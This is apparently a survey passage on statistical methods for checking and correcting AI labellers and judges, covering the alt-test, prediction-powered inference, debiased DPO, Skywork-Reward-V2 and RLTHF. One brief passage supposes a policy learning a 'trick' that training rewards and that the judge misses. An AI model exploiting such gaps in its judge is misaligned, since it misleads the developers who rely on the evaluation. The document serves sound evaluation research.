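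If people agree with each other no more than chance would predict, a model that labels at random agrees with them just as well. In the simulations, a random model never passed when human agreement (alpha) was above 0.1, but it passed 62% to 92% of the time when alpha was below 0.05. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs, such as images and speech, fell below that.

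Neither AltRA-Test nor the alt-test can detect errors that the model shares with people, such as a preference for longer answers, because human labels are their only reference. Both tests also compare the model with a single annotator, while in a labelling chain the model usually replaces all of them. If three people are each right on 85% of two-way choices, independently of one another, their majority vote will be right on 94%. A model as good as one person will be right on 85%, and asking it three times won't help much if it repeats its mistakes. Passing either test is therefore a reason to use the model instead of one more annotator, but not instead of a majority vote.

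### What developers usually check

Few developers run tests of this kind. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable AI behaviour, uses a more typical check. Six annotators labelled 90 model responses, with two annotators per response. The AI judge agreed with individual annotators 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), and the annotators agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76). The paper concludes that the judge is about as consistent with people as they are with each other.

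The design is sound because it includes human agreement as a reference point, but the sample is small. With 90 comparisons, the annotators' true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 81% to 94%, so the judge might match them or fall several points short. The alt-test would require evidence that any shortfall is within a stated allowance.

Near-perfect results on small samples can also mislead. In *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) built GuardSet, a collection of more than 208,000 requests used to train safety models. They converted the labels of over 55 existing datasets into "harmful" and "harmless", had DeepSeek-R1 write an explanation for each, and used GPT-4o-mini to discard examples whose label and explanation didn't match. Two annotators then checked 128 items. One agreed with all of them and the other with all but one (99.2%).

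If the true error rate is $p$, a random sample of $n$ items contains no errors with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is called the rule of three. For 128 items it gives a limit of 2.3%, so even finding no errors is compatible with about 4,800 bad examples in GuardSet. With one error, the limit is about 3.7%. Either rate would be good for a safety dataset. A bigger concern is that people who check an existing label and a fluent explanation may accept verdicts they wouldn't have reached themselves. The sample was large enough for an alt-test, but that would have needed a third annotator, and all three would have had to label the items without seeing the existing labels.

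Developers sometimes use human labels only to choose the model that will do the labelling. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open Swiss language model, describes separating ideologically controversial prompts from the rest. Volunteers provided 800 labels, and the developers compared several models and prompts against them. They chose Qwen3-32B, which reached 73% accuracy, and used it to sort the whole collection. Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026), in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*, confirm that the developers used the volunteers' labels to evaluate and calibrate the candidates, and that the chosen model labelled the full dataset.

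This requires few human labels, but choosing the best of several candidates doesn't show that the best is good enough. Whether 73% is a good result depends on how often the volunteers agreed about what counts as controversial. If the 800 prompts were typical, more than 100,000 of the roughly 450,000 in the final collection may be in the wrong group. The score is also slightly too high, because the developers picked the winner and reported its accuracy using the same labels. With 800 labels, picking the best of five equally good candidates would raise the score by at most about two points on average.

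In *Apertus*, a wrong label did limited damage. The label decided whether the answers to a prompt were scored by a standard reward model or by an AI judge using a list of constitutional values. A mislabeled prompt's answers were still scored, but by the wrong evaluator. The same error rate would be far more serious in labels that directly decide what a policy should refuse.

### Expert and safety-critical labels

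One objection to both tests is that a typical annotator is the wrong standard for medical advice or dangerous chemistry. A model could closely match crowd workers and repeat mistakes that an expert would have caught. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that weak annotators also make their test easier to pass. They ask researchers to report how well the annotators agree with each other, and to use a smaller allowance and more items when agreement is low.

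They also reply that the test can use experts as the standard. If only one expert is available, the test compares how well the model and non-experts match that expert's labels. This reflects the choice many developers face once the expert's time runs out, when either a model or non-experts must supply the remaining labels. Developers can also give more weight to better annotators, or require the model to beat more than half of the annotators.

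These changes address the complaint about whose judgement sets the standard, but not the more serious problem for safety labels, which is how the alt-test counts mistakes. Suppose three annotators agree on all 100 answers in a sample and mark 5 as harmful. A model that labels every answer safe is wrong on only those 5. With an allowance of 0.1, its p-value against each annotator is 0.012, so it beats all three and passes without detecting any of the harmful answers. With the allowance of 0.2 suggested for experts, it would pass even if 12 of the 100 answers were harmful.

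Calderon and colleagues found this flaw in the summary ratings. The experts gave the top score for factual consistency 89% of the time, so a judge that always gave the top score would have passed. To correct for this, Calderon and colleagues weight each item by the inverse of how common its label is, so that both classes count equally. The always-safe model then gets a $\rho_j^f$ of 0.5 against the annotators' 1 and fails. But the weighting reduces the statistical power of the 100 answers to that of about 19, because the result depends almost entirely on the 5 harmful ones. AltRA-Test handles this case better without weighting, because Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance and the allowance shrinks to zero when people agree perfectly.

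Pooling annotators can hide a model's failure within a demographic group. Omar and colleagues tested models on conversations that 123 people had rated for safety. Four models passed against the whole pool, but only Gemma 3 12B also passed within each of 13 demographic groups. The other three narrowly failed among Latinx annotators.

For safety labels, a developer also needs to know what share of harmful answers the labeller misses, and neither test sets a limit on that. By the rule of three, showing that the labeller misses fewer than 5% takes about 60 harmful answers with no misses. If 5% of answers are harmful, a random sample would need about 1,200 answers to include 60 harmful ones. Oversampling answers that look harmful requires fewer labels, but people may then never see answers that no model flags.

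*AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian tendencies in language models, used a preliminary AI judge to pick out likely cases for people to label, because fewer than 5% of responses were authoritarian. Its developers finally accepted a group of AI judges that caught 38% of authoritarian responses and wrongly flagged 3% of the others. If 5% of responses were authoritarian, these judges would agree with people about 94% of the time while missing most of the authoritarian responses. That was acceptable for *AuAu*, which only estimates how common such responses are and adjusts its totals for the judges' known error rates. But if the same labels were used to train a safety classifier, 62% of the authoritarian responses in its training data would be marked as harmless.

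## Correcting model labels with a small human sample

*AuAu* could use judges that missed most authoritarian responses because it adjusted the totals for the judges' known error rates. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a general method for this kind of adjustment. Whereas the alt-test is used to decide whether a model may replace people, prediction-powered inference uses both. The model labels everything, and people label a random sample, which is used to estimate the model's average error.

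### Adding back the average error

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a policy's answers are harmful. A judge labels $N$ answers, and both the judge and people label $n$ others from the same source. Let $Y$ be the human label on an answer (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) and $f$ the judge's label. With a bar for the average over the $N$ or the $n$ answers, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \bar f_N + (\bar Y_n - \bar f_n)$$

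The first term is the harm rate according to the judge. The bracket is the correction, which is positive if the judge is too lenient. The judge's bias enters the two parts with opposite signs, so on average it cancels, however large it is. The variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(f)}{N} + \frac{\text{Var}(Y - f)}{n}$$

Cheap model labels shrink the left-hand part. The right-hand part depends on how much the judge's errors vary, not on their average, so a judge that scored every answer exactly ten points too high would add nothing to it.

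For example, a model judge flags 10% of 10,000 answers as harmful. On 400 other answers that people also labeled, it passes 11 that people call harmful and flags one that people call harmless. The correction is (11 − 1)/400, or 2.5 percentage points, so the estimated harm rate is 12.5%. The estimate's standard error is 0.9 points, compared with 1.7 for the 400 human labels alone. People would have to label about 1,300 answers to get the same precision without the judge.

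A poor judge can make the estimate worse than the human sample alone. With plentiful model labels, the correction helps only if $\text{Var}(Y-f)$ is smaller than $\text{Var}(Y)$. If the judge and people call equally many answers harmful, this requires a correlation above 0.5 between their labels. A later version, PPI++, avoids the problem by multiplying the judge's labels by a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar Y_n + \lambda\,(\bar f_N - \bar f_n)$$

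Setting $\lambda = 0$ ignores the judge, and $\lambda = 1$ gives the original estimate. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), which applies the method to automatic metrics, notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$. At the best $\lambda$, the variance is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(Y)}{n}\left(1 - \rho^2\,\frac{N}{N+n}\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. This is never larger than the variance of the human sample alone. With unlimited model labels, a correlation of 0.5 makes 100 human labels worth 133, and a correlation of 0.9 makes them worth 526.

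### A reported harm rate of 10%

Agreement rates don't show which way a judge errs. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, used GPT-4o-mini to measure how often their policies responded harmfully. To check it, two of them labelled 100 responses it had judged unsafe and 100 it had judged safe, without seeing its verdicts. GPT-4o-mini matched the human labels on 93%, more than Claude Haiku 4.5 (91%), Llama Guard 2 (84.5%) or Claude Sonnet 5 (82%). But 13 of its 14 errors were unsafe responses it had judged safe.

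| GPT-4o-mini's verdict | People: unsafe | People: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 99 | 1 |
| Safe | 13 | 87 |

Suppose the judge reports a harm rate of 10% for some policy. If its verdicts are wrong as often as they were in this sample, the true rate is

0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 0.13 = 21.6%

That is more than double the reported rate. The corrected estimate is imprecise, because 13 errors in 100 safe verdicts are compatible with an error rate from 8% to 21%, which would put the true harm rate between 17% and 29%.

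The calculation assumes that a "safe" verdict is as likely to be wrong for this policy as in the checked sample. This is doubtful because Kumar and colleagues drew the sample from models both before and after safety training. According to the judge, the models responded harmfully about 85% of the time before safety training. A "safe" verdict is much more likely to be wrong when most of a model's responses are harmful.

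A developer could instead assume that the judge catches the same share of harmful responses everywhere. In the sample it caught 99 of 112, or 88.4%, and wrongly flagged 1 of 88 safe ones, or 1.1%. If $h$ is the true harm rate, then

$$0.884\,h + 0.011\,(1-h) = 0.10$$

and $h$ is 10.2%. Because the sample contained equal numbers of both verdicts, 88.4% is probably too high, but a rough adjustment for this raises the answer only to about 11%. The same 200 labels therefore support a true rate of 11% or 22%, depending on which error rates carry over. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's catch rate and false-alarm rate into the estimate, and can let them vary between kinds of output.

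The choice also affects one of the paper's arguments. Averaged over three models, the judge's labels gave harm rates of 23.5% after standard DPO and 9.9% after the new training method. Kumar and colleagues argue that the true gap is probably larger than these 13.6 points because the judge misses harm. If the judge catches the same share of harmful responses after both methods, the gap would be 15.6 points. If instead its "harmful" and "harmless" verdicts each have the same error rate after both methods, the true harm rates are 33.2% and 21.5%, and the gap shrinks to 11.7 points. The new method has the lower harm rate under both assumptions, but measuring its advantage would take a random human-labelled sample from each policy.

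GPT-4o-mini had also filtered the training data, keeping only the 10,931 of 92,840 preference pairs in which it labeled the preferred response safe and the rejected one unsafe. If 13% of its safe labels were wrong there too, about 1,400 of the preferred responses would be harmful.

### Claude's labels on R-Judge

*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Martinon, Merad and Raki, 2026) presents GLIDE, a free Python library that collects several versions of the method. The library, released in May, is meant for evaluating AI agents, where an expert may charge several dollars to review one record of an agent's actions, while a model judge costs cents.

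The main test used R-Judge, a set of 568 conversations between users and AI agents that experts had labeled as safe or risky. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labeled 65.5% of the conversations risky, while the experts labeled 52.5% risky. The model's labels had a correlation of 0.59 with the experts' labels, which implies that they agreed on about 79% of the conversations. The team hid all but 100 of the expert labels, estimated the share of risky conversations, and repeated this 1,000 times with different draws of 100 labels.

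| Method | Width of 90% interval (points) | Equivalent number of human labels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 human labels only | 16.4 | 100 |
| PPI++ | 13.7 | 143 |
| PPI++, sampling more where Claude was unsure | 13.5 | 148 |
| PPI++, separately for each of five application areas | 13.1 | 157 |
| Claude's labels only | 6.6 | Not valid |

Claude's labels alone gave the narrowest interval, but it was centred on the wrong number and contained the true rate far less often than it should have. The other intervals contained the true rate about as often as intended. The variance formula predicts 140 for plain PPI++, close to the 143 observed.

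The best result came from correcting each application area separately, which helps when a judge is better at some kinds of task than others. But 100 labels spread over five areas is about 20 per area, fewer than the minimum of 50 that Martinon and colleagues recommend. The intervals were still reliable here, though they may not be for smaller or less balanced groups.

These savings are useful but modest, and more model labels would not have increased them much. With a correlation of 0.59, even unlimited model labels would make 100 human labels worth only 153 under plain PPI++. A better judge would help more. In a simulation with a correlation of 0.9, GLIDE made 500 human labels and 1,000 model labels worth about 1,100 human ones.

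### The twofold limit

Model labels save the least human labeling when the judged model is as good as the judge, which is when developers most need the savings. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. This limit holds however many model labels the developer collects.

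An example shows where the limit comes from. If a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right and a judge gives 100 wrong verdicts on them, the best case is that the judge rejects all 100 bad answers and also 100 good ones. Half of its rejections are then wrong. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the truth is 0.44, so 100 human labels combined with those verdicts are worth at most 180 human labels alone. If the judge instead passes 50 bad answers and rejects 50 good ones, they are worth about 125. As the model approaches perfection, with the judge still making as many errors as the model, the best case approaches 200 but never exceeds it.

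The limit is especially relevant to safety. If a policy is safe on 99% of its answers, a judge must be right more than 99% of the time to save more than half of the human labels. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments on multiple-choice questions and chat comparisons, judges saved more than half of the labels only when leading models judged much weaker ones. Many labelling chains pair a strong labeller with a weaker policy, but a policy that judges itself, as in DeepSeek-V4, lacks that advantage.

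Leaving the judge uncorrected can be worse, because its errors may reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 right and 10 more. On the 20 questions where the judge is wrong, it marks a model correct only if that model is wrong too. It therefore scores A at 95 and B at 90, although B is better.

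A judge that usually agrees with people can still rank models in the wrong order. If it agrees with people on a share $r$ of answers, its bias can be as large as $1-r$ in either direction, and it can differ between models. In the worst case, two models must differ by more than $2(1-r)$ for the ranking to be safe. At the 93% agreement that Kumar and colleagues measured, that threshold is 14 points, slightly more than the gap they reported between training methods.

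### Correcting the training loss

Measuring a judge's average error does not repair the labels themselves, so an evaluator or policy trained on them would still learn the judge's mistakes. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same correction to training. Their main method, debiased DPO (DDPO), calculates the DPO loss on many model-labelled pairs and subtracts an estimate of how much the labeller's mistakes distort it:

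$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ell_j(\hat z_j) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\big(\ell_i(\hat z_i) - \ell_i(z_i)\big)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the DPO loss on pair $i$, $\hat z_i$ is the labeller's choice and $z_i$ is the human's. The bracket is zero wherever the two agree, so only disagreements contribute. The weight $w_i$ corrects for human-labelled answers that come from a different model. If the model that wrote the main dataset is twice as likely as that other model to write one answer in a pair and three times as likely to write the other, the pair counts six times.

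When the human and model labels disagree, the bracketed term simplifies to how much more the policy favours the human choice than it did at the start of training. Because this margin is subtracted, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. A large network could therefore keep lowering its loss by memorising the disputed pairs, without learning anything general. The theory rules this out by assuming that rewards are bounded and that the class of possible policies is not too complex.

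It also assumes that human choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the human-labelled data cover the kinds of answer in the main dataset. Under these conditions, the expected reward lost, compared with the best possible policy, is at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\beta\epsilon}\left(\sqrt{\frac{v}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{v\,\nu}{n}} + \sqrt{\nu}\;\lVert\hat w - w\rVert\right)$$

where $v$ measures the complexity of the policies, $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty, $\epsilon$ reflects how well the human data cover the answers, and $\nu$ is the rate at which labeller and people disagree. The last term is the cost of misestimating the weights, and it disappears if the same known model wrote all the answers. The middle term shows what a good labeller contributes. If it disagrees with people on 20% of pairs, then in this term 1,000 human labels count like 5,000.

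In the main experiments, Xia and colleagues reversed 40% of the labels at random, then restored the correct label on a fifth of the pairs. They compared DDPO with ordinary DPO on the same mixture and with DPO on fully correct labels. In another test, they used the small model Qwen3-1.7B as the labeller and used labels from Qwen3-30B in place of human labels. The table shows win rates, which are comparable only within a row.

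| Task | DPO on the mixture | DDPO | DPO on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing positive film reviews | 83.9 | 93.3 | 96.1 |
| Summaries | 65.0 | 78.8 | 80.4 |
| Dialogue | 55.3 | 67.1 | 68.0 |
| Dialogue, Qwen3-1.7B as labeller | 72.3 | 79.1 | 83.7 |

These gains are large, but random reversals are a weak test of a method for removing bias. Random mistakes average out, so much of the improvement may come from restoring the signal's strength. The last row is a more realistic test because a real model made the mistakes. DDPO recovered about 60% of the loss there, although Qwen3-30B both supplied the "human" labels and graded the result.

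The main comparisons also lack a policy trained only on the correct fifth of the labels. Without one, readers can't tell how much the model labels added to the human ones, which a developer would want to know when deciding whether to buy them.

Xia and colleagues offer another method, DIPO, that doesn't need the Bradley-Terry assumption. It estimates how often people would prefer the policy's answers to the starting model's, then subtracts the labeller's weighted average error. Errors in the weights and in the labeller's preferences matter only through their product, so getting either one right is enough. They prove that no standard estimator has a lower variance when model labels are plentiful. But the proof requires the labeller's error to shrink towards zero as the data grow, which doesn't happen if the labeller has a fixed bias.

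DIPO's results are also less impressive. On summaries with 40% of labels reversed, it won 71.7% of comparisons and its uncorrected version won 66.2%, but a different uncorrected method won 73.1%. Another test used Qwen3-30B as the labeller and gpt-oss-20b in place of people. The two models agreed on 78% of pairs, and the correction raised the win rate only from 77.6% to 79.0%. Also giving the gpt-oss-20b labels extra weight raised it to 82.4%.

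### Teachers that estimate errors

The residual-as-teacher method of Yamamoto and Wainwright corrects a labeller's bias by training the labeller, called the teacher, to predict the student's errors instead of the labels. The teacher learns from the student's errors on examples with known responses, then estimates the student's errors on new examples. The student adjusts its predictions accordingly, and the cycle repeats until the student stops changing.

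If a teacher always reports half of the true value and the truth is 10, a student that copies the teacher learns 5 and stays there. With residual-as-teacher, the teacher reports the student's error instead. A student that starts at 0 is too low by 10, so the teacher reports an error of 5 and the student moves to 5. The student is then too low by 5, so the teacher reports 2.5 and the student moves to 7.5, then 8.75, and so on towards 10. The teacher is still as biased, but the bias applies to an error that keeps shrinking. The method fails if the teacher can't detect a pattern at all, because it then reports an error of zero and the student never moves.

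The main guarantee concerns kernel ridge regression, a form of smooth curve fitting that pulls predictions towards zero much like the teacher in this example. It assumes a squared-error loss and a student that can represent the true curve. If the new examples resemble the labelled ones, the student's squared error falls in proportion to

$$n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of examples with true responses and $\alpha$ describes how smooth the curve is. With $\alpha = 1$, eight times as many examples cut the error to a quarter. Yamamoto and Wainwright prove that no method can achieve a faster rate from the same data. In simulations, they also tried a neural network teacher with only two hidden units, too few to fit the curve. Students that copied it stopped improving, while students trained on its error estimates kept getting better as the data grew.

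*Iterative Calibration and Learning* (Hu, Zhang and Simchi-Levi, 2026) extends the idea to language models. In its setting, a trusted reward is available for one set of prompts (the source) but not for the prompts that matter (the target). At a random point in a teacher's answer to a source prompt, the algorithm picks either the teacher's next token or one that the student suggests. It then has a reference model complete the answer and uses the reward to adjust a copy of the teacher. The student learns from this adjusted copy on the target prompts.

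Hu and colleagues prove that this student approaches the best policy its architecture allows. They also construct a case where a student that copies the original teacher never approaches that policy, even though the teacher is better than every possible student. The proof assumes simplified language models and an exact reward. It also assumes that the same parameters describe the best behaviour on both source and target prompts, so that whatever corrects the teacher on one group of prompts corrects it on the other. A teacher that was too lenient about medical advice but not about cooking would meet this condition only if the model's features could distinguish the two subjects.

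### Samples that no longer fit

All these methods use human judgments of some answers to draw conclusions about answers that people never saw. GLIDE assumes that both sets come from the same population and has no way to handle a difference between them. If a developer measures a judge's error on answers from last year's model, the correction may not hold for answers from a newer one.

Weights like those in DDPO can compensate in principle, but they become unstable for long texts. If one model gives each token of a 200-token answer a probability 5% higher than another model does, the whole answer is about 17,000 times more likely under the first. A few such answers would dominate the correction. Xia and colleagues cap the weights in DIPO to prevent this, but capping reintroduces some of the bias outside the conditions of their theory.

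If people label only answers that look suspicious, the model's average error in that sample won't match its average among the other answers. A developer who knows each answer's chance of selection can correct for this by weighting each human label by the inverse of that chance. The correction is harder when earlier results determine what people label next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most uses of the method in AI evaluation assume a fixed sampling scheme, and develops a version for rankings in which earlier votes influence which models people compare next.

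Rare harms are hard to correct for even with a perfect random sample. Suppose 0.5% of answers are harmful and the judge misses half of them. A sample of 400 answers will contain none of the missed ones 37% of the time. The correction is then zero or negative, and the calculated interval is too narrow because it is based on a sample with no missed harms. Checking equal numbers of safe and unsafe verdicts, as Kumar and colleagues did, doesn't solve this, because the missed harms are among the answers judged safe, and only about one in 400 of those is harmful.

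The human sample goes out of date as training changes the policy. As in the gold-judge experiments, a trick that was too rare to appear in a test sample can become common once training rewards it. If half of the answers come to use it, a correction measured at the start will be badly wrong. DIPO recalculates its weights as the policy changes, but reweighting doesn't help if none of the human-labelled answers contains the trick. The developer needs new human labels on the policy's latest answers. Collecting 400 labels at each of ten checkpoints takes 4,000 labels for one training run.

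## Skywork-Reward-V2 and RLTHF: where the remaining human labels are spent

The corrections in the previous section rely on people labelling random samples, so people spend most of their time on answers the labeller already got right. Two pipelines try to use human labels more selectively. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) uses carefully checked human labels to guide a group of model labellers. *RLTHF* (reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback; Xu, Chakraborty et al., 2025) uses a reward model to find the labels most likely to be wrong and sends only those to people.

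### How Skywork divided the work

Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Models had written the prompts or answers in almost all of them. Simply adding more of this data didn't help. A reward model trained on all the popular public collections together averaged 68.9 on seven benchmarks, slightly below the 69.4 from the best single collection.

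Over about nine months, fewer than 20 trained annotators and some of the researchers checked part of the pool. Language models first wrote notes on each pair, covering the task type, whether the preference was objective, how controversial it was, what a good answer needed, and a guideline for judging that pair. Annotators corrected these notes and chose the better answer. Each pair took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost $0.10 to $0.70. The annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded any they couldn't decide, so the human labels include little on contested questions.

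Liu and colleagues report only that people fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs. At their stated pace of 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week, people would produce about 80,000 to 120,000 in nine months, which is less than 0.5% of the 26 million pairs in the final training set.

These labels guided the model labellers over eight rounds. In each round, the team trained a reward model on model labels and tested it on the human-labelled pairs. If $p$ is the probability that the reward model gave to the human choice, the team retrieved $k$ similar pairs from the unchecked pool:

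$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

The team therefore added eight new pairs for each pair that the reward model got wrong, three for a pair with $p = 0.7$, and one for a pair with $p = 0.95$. Several strong models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then labelled the new pairs. Their prompts included up to eight similar pairs with human labels, and the team combined repeated votes from all the models.

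This first stage covered about a million pairs. The second stage covered the rest and involved no people. The team trained a separate reward model on the human-verified pairs alone. The team kept a pair if its existing label agreed with this model and with either the best first-stage reward model or the model labellers. When the best first-stage model disagreed with a label, the model labellers reviewed the pair. The team discarded 14 million pairs, and in one experiment it reversed labels in the discarded pool and added those pairs back.

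### What human verification added

Liu and colleagues repeated the first stage without human guidance, using only the reward model and the model labellers to filter the data. The table shows the average benchmark score of the reward models trained on each version of the data.

| Round | No curation | Human-guided: kept pairs | Human-guided: kept and reversed pairs | Models only: kept pairs | Models only: kept and reversed pairs |
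|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70.0 | 71.0 | 73.0 | 71.0 | 70.5 |
| 1 | 70.5 | 74.0 | 77.0 | 71.5 | 71.0 |
| 4 | 71.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 | 72.2 | 72.0 |
| 8 | 72.2 | 79.0 | 83.0 | 74.2 | 74.5 |

By the eighth round, human guidance added 4.8 points when the training data included only pairs the filter kept, and 8.5 points when it also included rejected pairs with their labels reversed. Including the reversed pairs added 4 points with human guidance and almost nothing without it. This makes sense, because reversing a label that the filter wrongly rejected turns a good example into a bad one.

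A human check of the second stage supports this conclusion. People agreed with 92% of the reversals made by Skywork's two reward models and 86% of the labels the models kept. With two older Skywork reward models as the filter, the figures were only 60% and 71%, no better than with the stronger of the two alone. The reward model trained only on human-verified pairs reached 88% and 84% alone, so it accounts for most of the improvement. Even so, if the 86% holds for all 26 million kept pairs, people would choose the other answer in about 3.6 million of them.

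More detailed tests, of the first round only, show that unaided people were not the main source of the gain. Filtering by models alone raised the reward model's score by 0.1 points, and showing those models similar human-labelled pairs added 0.9. Human filtering raised the score by 2.3. In a separate comparison, the gain was 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, 1.1 when they also had the model-written notes, and 3.2 when they could also use search engines and language models. The three groups of pairs already differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain from unaided annotators could be noise.

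The final reward models did well for their size:

| Reward model or judge | Average of seven benchmarks | PPE Preference (human votes) | JudgeBench (objective correctness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 70.9 | 65.3 | 67.6 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 75.2 | 67.6 | 72.9 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 77.8 | 69.5 | 69.5 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 79.3 | 70.6 | 73.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 72.3 | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 77.1 | 69.1 | 69.2 |
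| Llama 3.1, 8B | 85.8 | 77.3 | 80.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B, with reversed pairs | 88.6 | 79.8 | 83.4 |
| Best earlier open reward model, 70B | 73.8 | 64.2 | 70.2 |
| Combined vote of the model labellers | 86.0 | 75.7 | 87.8 |

The 1.7-billion-parameter model beat the best earlier open reward model, which was about 40 times larger. With the same data and 8 billion parameters, the reward model built on Llama scored 6.5 points higher than the one built on Qwen. The best reward model beat the combined vote of its labellers on average, though not on objective correctness.

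Most of these benchmarks use labels from models or automatic checks, and the ranking changes when people supply the labels. On an internal set of human judgments, the 1.7-billion-parameter model agreed with people on 71.0% of pairs, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o, although its benchmark average was almost five points higher than GPT-4o's. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached 81.2%.

Liu and colleagues couldn't afford to run the newest reasoning models at scale, so better labelling models might now do more without human guidance than the ones they used.

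### When the annotator uses a language model

Skywork's annotators could consult search engines and models such as GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. They were not allowed to rely entirely on a model, and they made the final decision themselves. They had to use a search engine for factual claims, and they had a model run any code. To save time, the team also had models mark answers to objective questions as correct or incorrect in advance. Annotators still read the answers but no longer had to ask a model themselves.

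Liu and colleagues call the results human annotation, and a person did make each final choice, but these labels are not independent of the models they help to check. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 each wrote notes and guidelines, advised annotators, and labelled further pairs. If GPT-4o treats a false claim as true, it could write a guideline that favours the claim, tell the annotator that the claim is correct, and later label similar pairs the same way. A comparison between GPT-4o's labels and the human ones would then count the error as agreement.

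In one of the paper's comparisons, the team relabelled the human-verified objective pairs. Models alone matched the existing labels on 75% of pairs, people without language models on 81%, and people combined with models and retrieved examples on 93%. This comparison favours the combined method because the existing labels also came from people with model assistance. It can't show how many of the unaided people's disagreements with the existing labels were their own mistakes and how many arose because a model had misled the original annotator.

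Seeing a model's output may lead annotators to defer to it, but it may also help them catch things they would otherwise miss. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), which proposes a method for labelling historical documents, cites research in which annotators who saw a model's labels became more confident and tended to defer to those labels, but worked no faster. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of labelling personal attributes such as "vegetarian" in text, annotators were usually right when they applied a label but often found only about half of the cases. They saw the model's answers only after making a first judgement. Skywork could have done the same and recorded both judgements, which would have kept the benefit of the tools and also provided an independent human label.

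### How RLTHF finds suspect labels

Xu and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, first had GPT-4o label every pair and trained a reward model on the labels. For each pair, they then subtracted the reward model's score for the answer GPT-4o rejected from its score for the answer GPT-4o chose. A large positive gap means that the label fits the patterns in the rest of the data. A negative gap means that the reward model scored the rejected answer higher, even though it was trained on the opposite label. For example, if GPT-4o nearly always chooses summaries that include the writer's main question but once chooses a summary that omits it, the reward model will probably score that summary below the rejected one.

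The gaps, sorted from largest to smallest, form a curve with two sharp bends. Labels above the upper bend, the "elbow", are mostly right, and those below the lower bend, the "knee", are often wrong. If the elbow is at a gap of +4, the method automatically reverses labels with gaps below −4, because they conflict so strongly with the reward model's scores. People start with the pairs just above −4, where the label is doubtful but the right answer is less clear.

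The next reward model trains on the human-corrected pairs, each repeated four times, and on the model labels that seem most likely to be correct. The cut-off for these model labels starts strict and loosens in later rounds as the labels improve. The new reward model's curve then exposes other suspect pairs. Xu and colleagues ran this cycle on a random quarter of each dataset, and humans labelled 4% of that quarter in each round. The last reward model then labelled the full dataset.

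The RLTHF paper tested the method on Anthropic's dialogues (HH-RLHF) and OpenAI's Reddit summaries (TL;DR), which Google had also used to compare RLAIF with RLHF. Humans labeled 6% of the dialogue pairs (roughly 9,700) and 7% of the summary pairs (roughly 6,500). In the table, accuracy is agreement with reference labels on test pairs. The win rates come from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which compared each DPO-trained policy with its starting model.

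| Measure | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with GPT-4o's labels | 74.7% | 78.8% |
| Accuracy after targeted correction | 89.6% | 88.0% |
| Accuracy after relabelling the full dataset | 91.8% | 89.6% |
| Win rate, GPT-4o's labels | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Win rate, same number of random human labels added | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| Win rate, RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Win rate, reference labels for every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

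RLTHF improved accuracy 15.9 times as much per human label as labelling randomly chosen examples did on the dialogues, and 5.3 times as much on the summaries. These ratios imply that labelling randomly chosen examples raised accuracy by only one or two points.

But the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing the right pairs. In another experiment, which started from GPT-4o mini's labels, Xu and colleagues kept the targeted selection but removed the repetition and the strict cut-off. After five rounds, accuracy had risen only from 75.0% to 75.8% on the dialogues and from 74.7% to 76.0% on the summaries, compared with 87.7% and 83.7% for the full method. Without the other two steps, targeted labels achieved about as little as random ones. A test of random human labels with the same repetition and cut-off is missing, and it could show that much of RLTHF's advantage comes from those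 two steps rather than from which pairs it picks.

### A human reference made by a reward model

Where RLTHF needs a human label, Xu and colleagues used one already in the dataset instead of collecting a new one. They had trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed every label that contradicted it, 25% in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. They used the resulting labels as the ground truth in all their experiments.

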